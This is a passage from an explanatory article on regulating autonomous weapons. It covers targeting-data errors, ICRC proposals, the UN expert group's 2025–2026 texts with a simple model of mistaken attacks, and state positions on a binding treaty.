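Other mistakes would need different fixes. If officers had good data but ignored a warning, the military would need a procedure that stops a strike until someone has responded to the warning. If officers trusted targeting software too much, they would need to be required to check its output and given time to do so. A single strike could involve more than one of these mistakes.

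Speed makes errors in the data more dangerous. If 1 percent of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date, ten strikes will hit something other than what the planners expect. Checking every target for 20 minutes would take about 333 hours of work, or one day with 14 people on duty around the clock. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably provide that many people, though it may not be able to get fresh images of every site as quickly.

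The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, a few weeks after it announced the Minab investigation. Bloomberg reports that the new version includes more on reducing civilian harm and also describes possible systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A military spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years, so they may not have been a response to Minab. The document isn't public, so it is hard to judge how the material on civilian harm relates to the material on AI.

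### Limits on place, time and target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives a simpler example of information going out of date in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus is a lawful target while an army uses it to carry soldiers. If it goes back to carrying civilians before an autonomous weapon strikes, the weapon may attack a protected object.

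The ICRC wants states to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a bus or a building, these don't switch between civilian and military status depending on their current use, so software wouldn't have to work out how somebody is using them. It would still have to recognise a tank correctly and avoid hurting people near it.

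The ICRC addressed its paper to a group of government experts who had spent three years working on possible rules for autonomous weapons, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several specific protections for civilians:

- Nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires.
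- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning during the mission.
- Operators should be able to deactivate it in good time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself.
- States should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

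These limits do for a weapon roughly what an operational design domain does for a car. A simple model shows why they matter. Suppose a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours, that r civilian vehicles resembling its targets appear per square kilometre per hour, and that the software mistakes each one for a target with probability p. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

r × A × T × p

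If r is 0.2 and p is 1 percent, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour makes an average of 0.01 mistaken attacks per mission, or one per hundred missions. With the same software, searching 100 square kilometres for six hours raises the average to 1.2 per mission. A limit on the number of attacks would also cap the damage if p turned out to be much higher than estimated from tests.

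Real traffic is unevenly spread and mistakes tend to cluster, so the numbers mean little on their own. But commanders can control the area and duration far more easily than engineers can improve the software's judgment, and an inspector can check both afterwards.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report covers any system that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without its operator stepping in. In a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that coverage depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between a formation that people have picked out and a class of targets within which the system chooses.

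The law scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this wording may cover more than states intended. The wording refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. On a literal reading, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can help find targets.

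Under the new wording, the unarmed supply truck might count as part of a weapon system and need a legal review if its cameras can pass the positions of nearby vehicles to a missile battery, even though the American directive excludes unarmed platforms. But the chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, so states may well read it more narrowly.

Other changes weakened the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version does not mention design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

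Removing "predictability" and "reliability" matters to engineers because these are among the few terms in such a document that they could turn into a test. The ICRC had called them essential a few weeks earlier. Commanders still have to anticipate a weapon's effects, which is impossible if the weapon is unpredictable, and defenders of the cut could point to this. But that duty leaves the commander to discover a problem that a developer could have been required to fix. The American directive requires AI in weapons to be traceable and reliable, so American objections to these words are unlikely to have been technical.

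### Should the limits be binding?

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its case against weapons that target people concerns soldiers as well as civilians, because a soldier can become protected from attack within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded. An artillery shell can't recognise a surrender either, but it lands soon after the gunners choose where to aim, whereas an autonomous weapon may wait for hours before it finds someone.

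States could object that a complete ban would cover weapons used where civilians are unlikely to be, such as at a minefield's edge or on a remote front line. The ICRC answers that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, who would use them elsewhere.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine-made transcript, Austria called for negotiations on a protocol and complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the September text. Responding to the case for new rules, Russia said that the law of war already applies in full, that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Turkey told the experts that their work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The United States also prefers national guidelines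 and sought flexibility over human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. This is the military form of the net-risk argument for robotaxis. A weapon that identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier might kill fewer bystanders. But while outsiders can check much of Waymo's evidence, they have less to go on with weapons. According to a news article, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a given attack. Without that information, nobody outside the armed forces can test the argument by comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers.

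The claim that existing law is enough is stronger. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. The proposed limits on area, duration and type of target would add something because others could check whether a state has complied, much as a speed limit is easier to check than a duty to drive carefully. The general duties would still have to cover cases that nobody foresaw.

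On 21 November 2026, the states in the convention agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

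The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text. For that reason, some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but the countries that oppose binding rules, which make many of the weapons, would probably not join it.

Either kind of treaty might not cover strikes like the one on Minab. The September definition covers weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. If a person approved the school as a target from a list that software had helped compile, the new rules would not apply, and the children would have had only the protection of the existing law of war.
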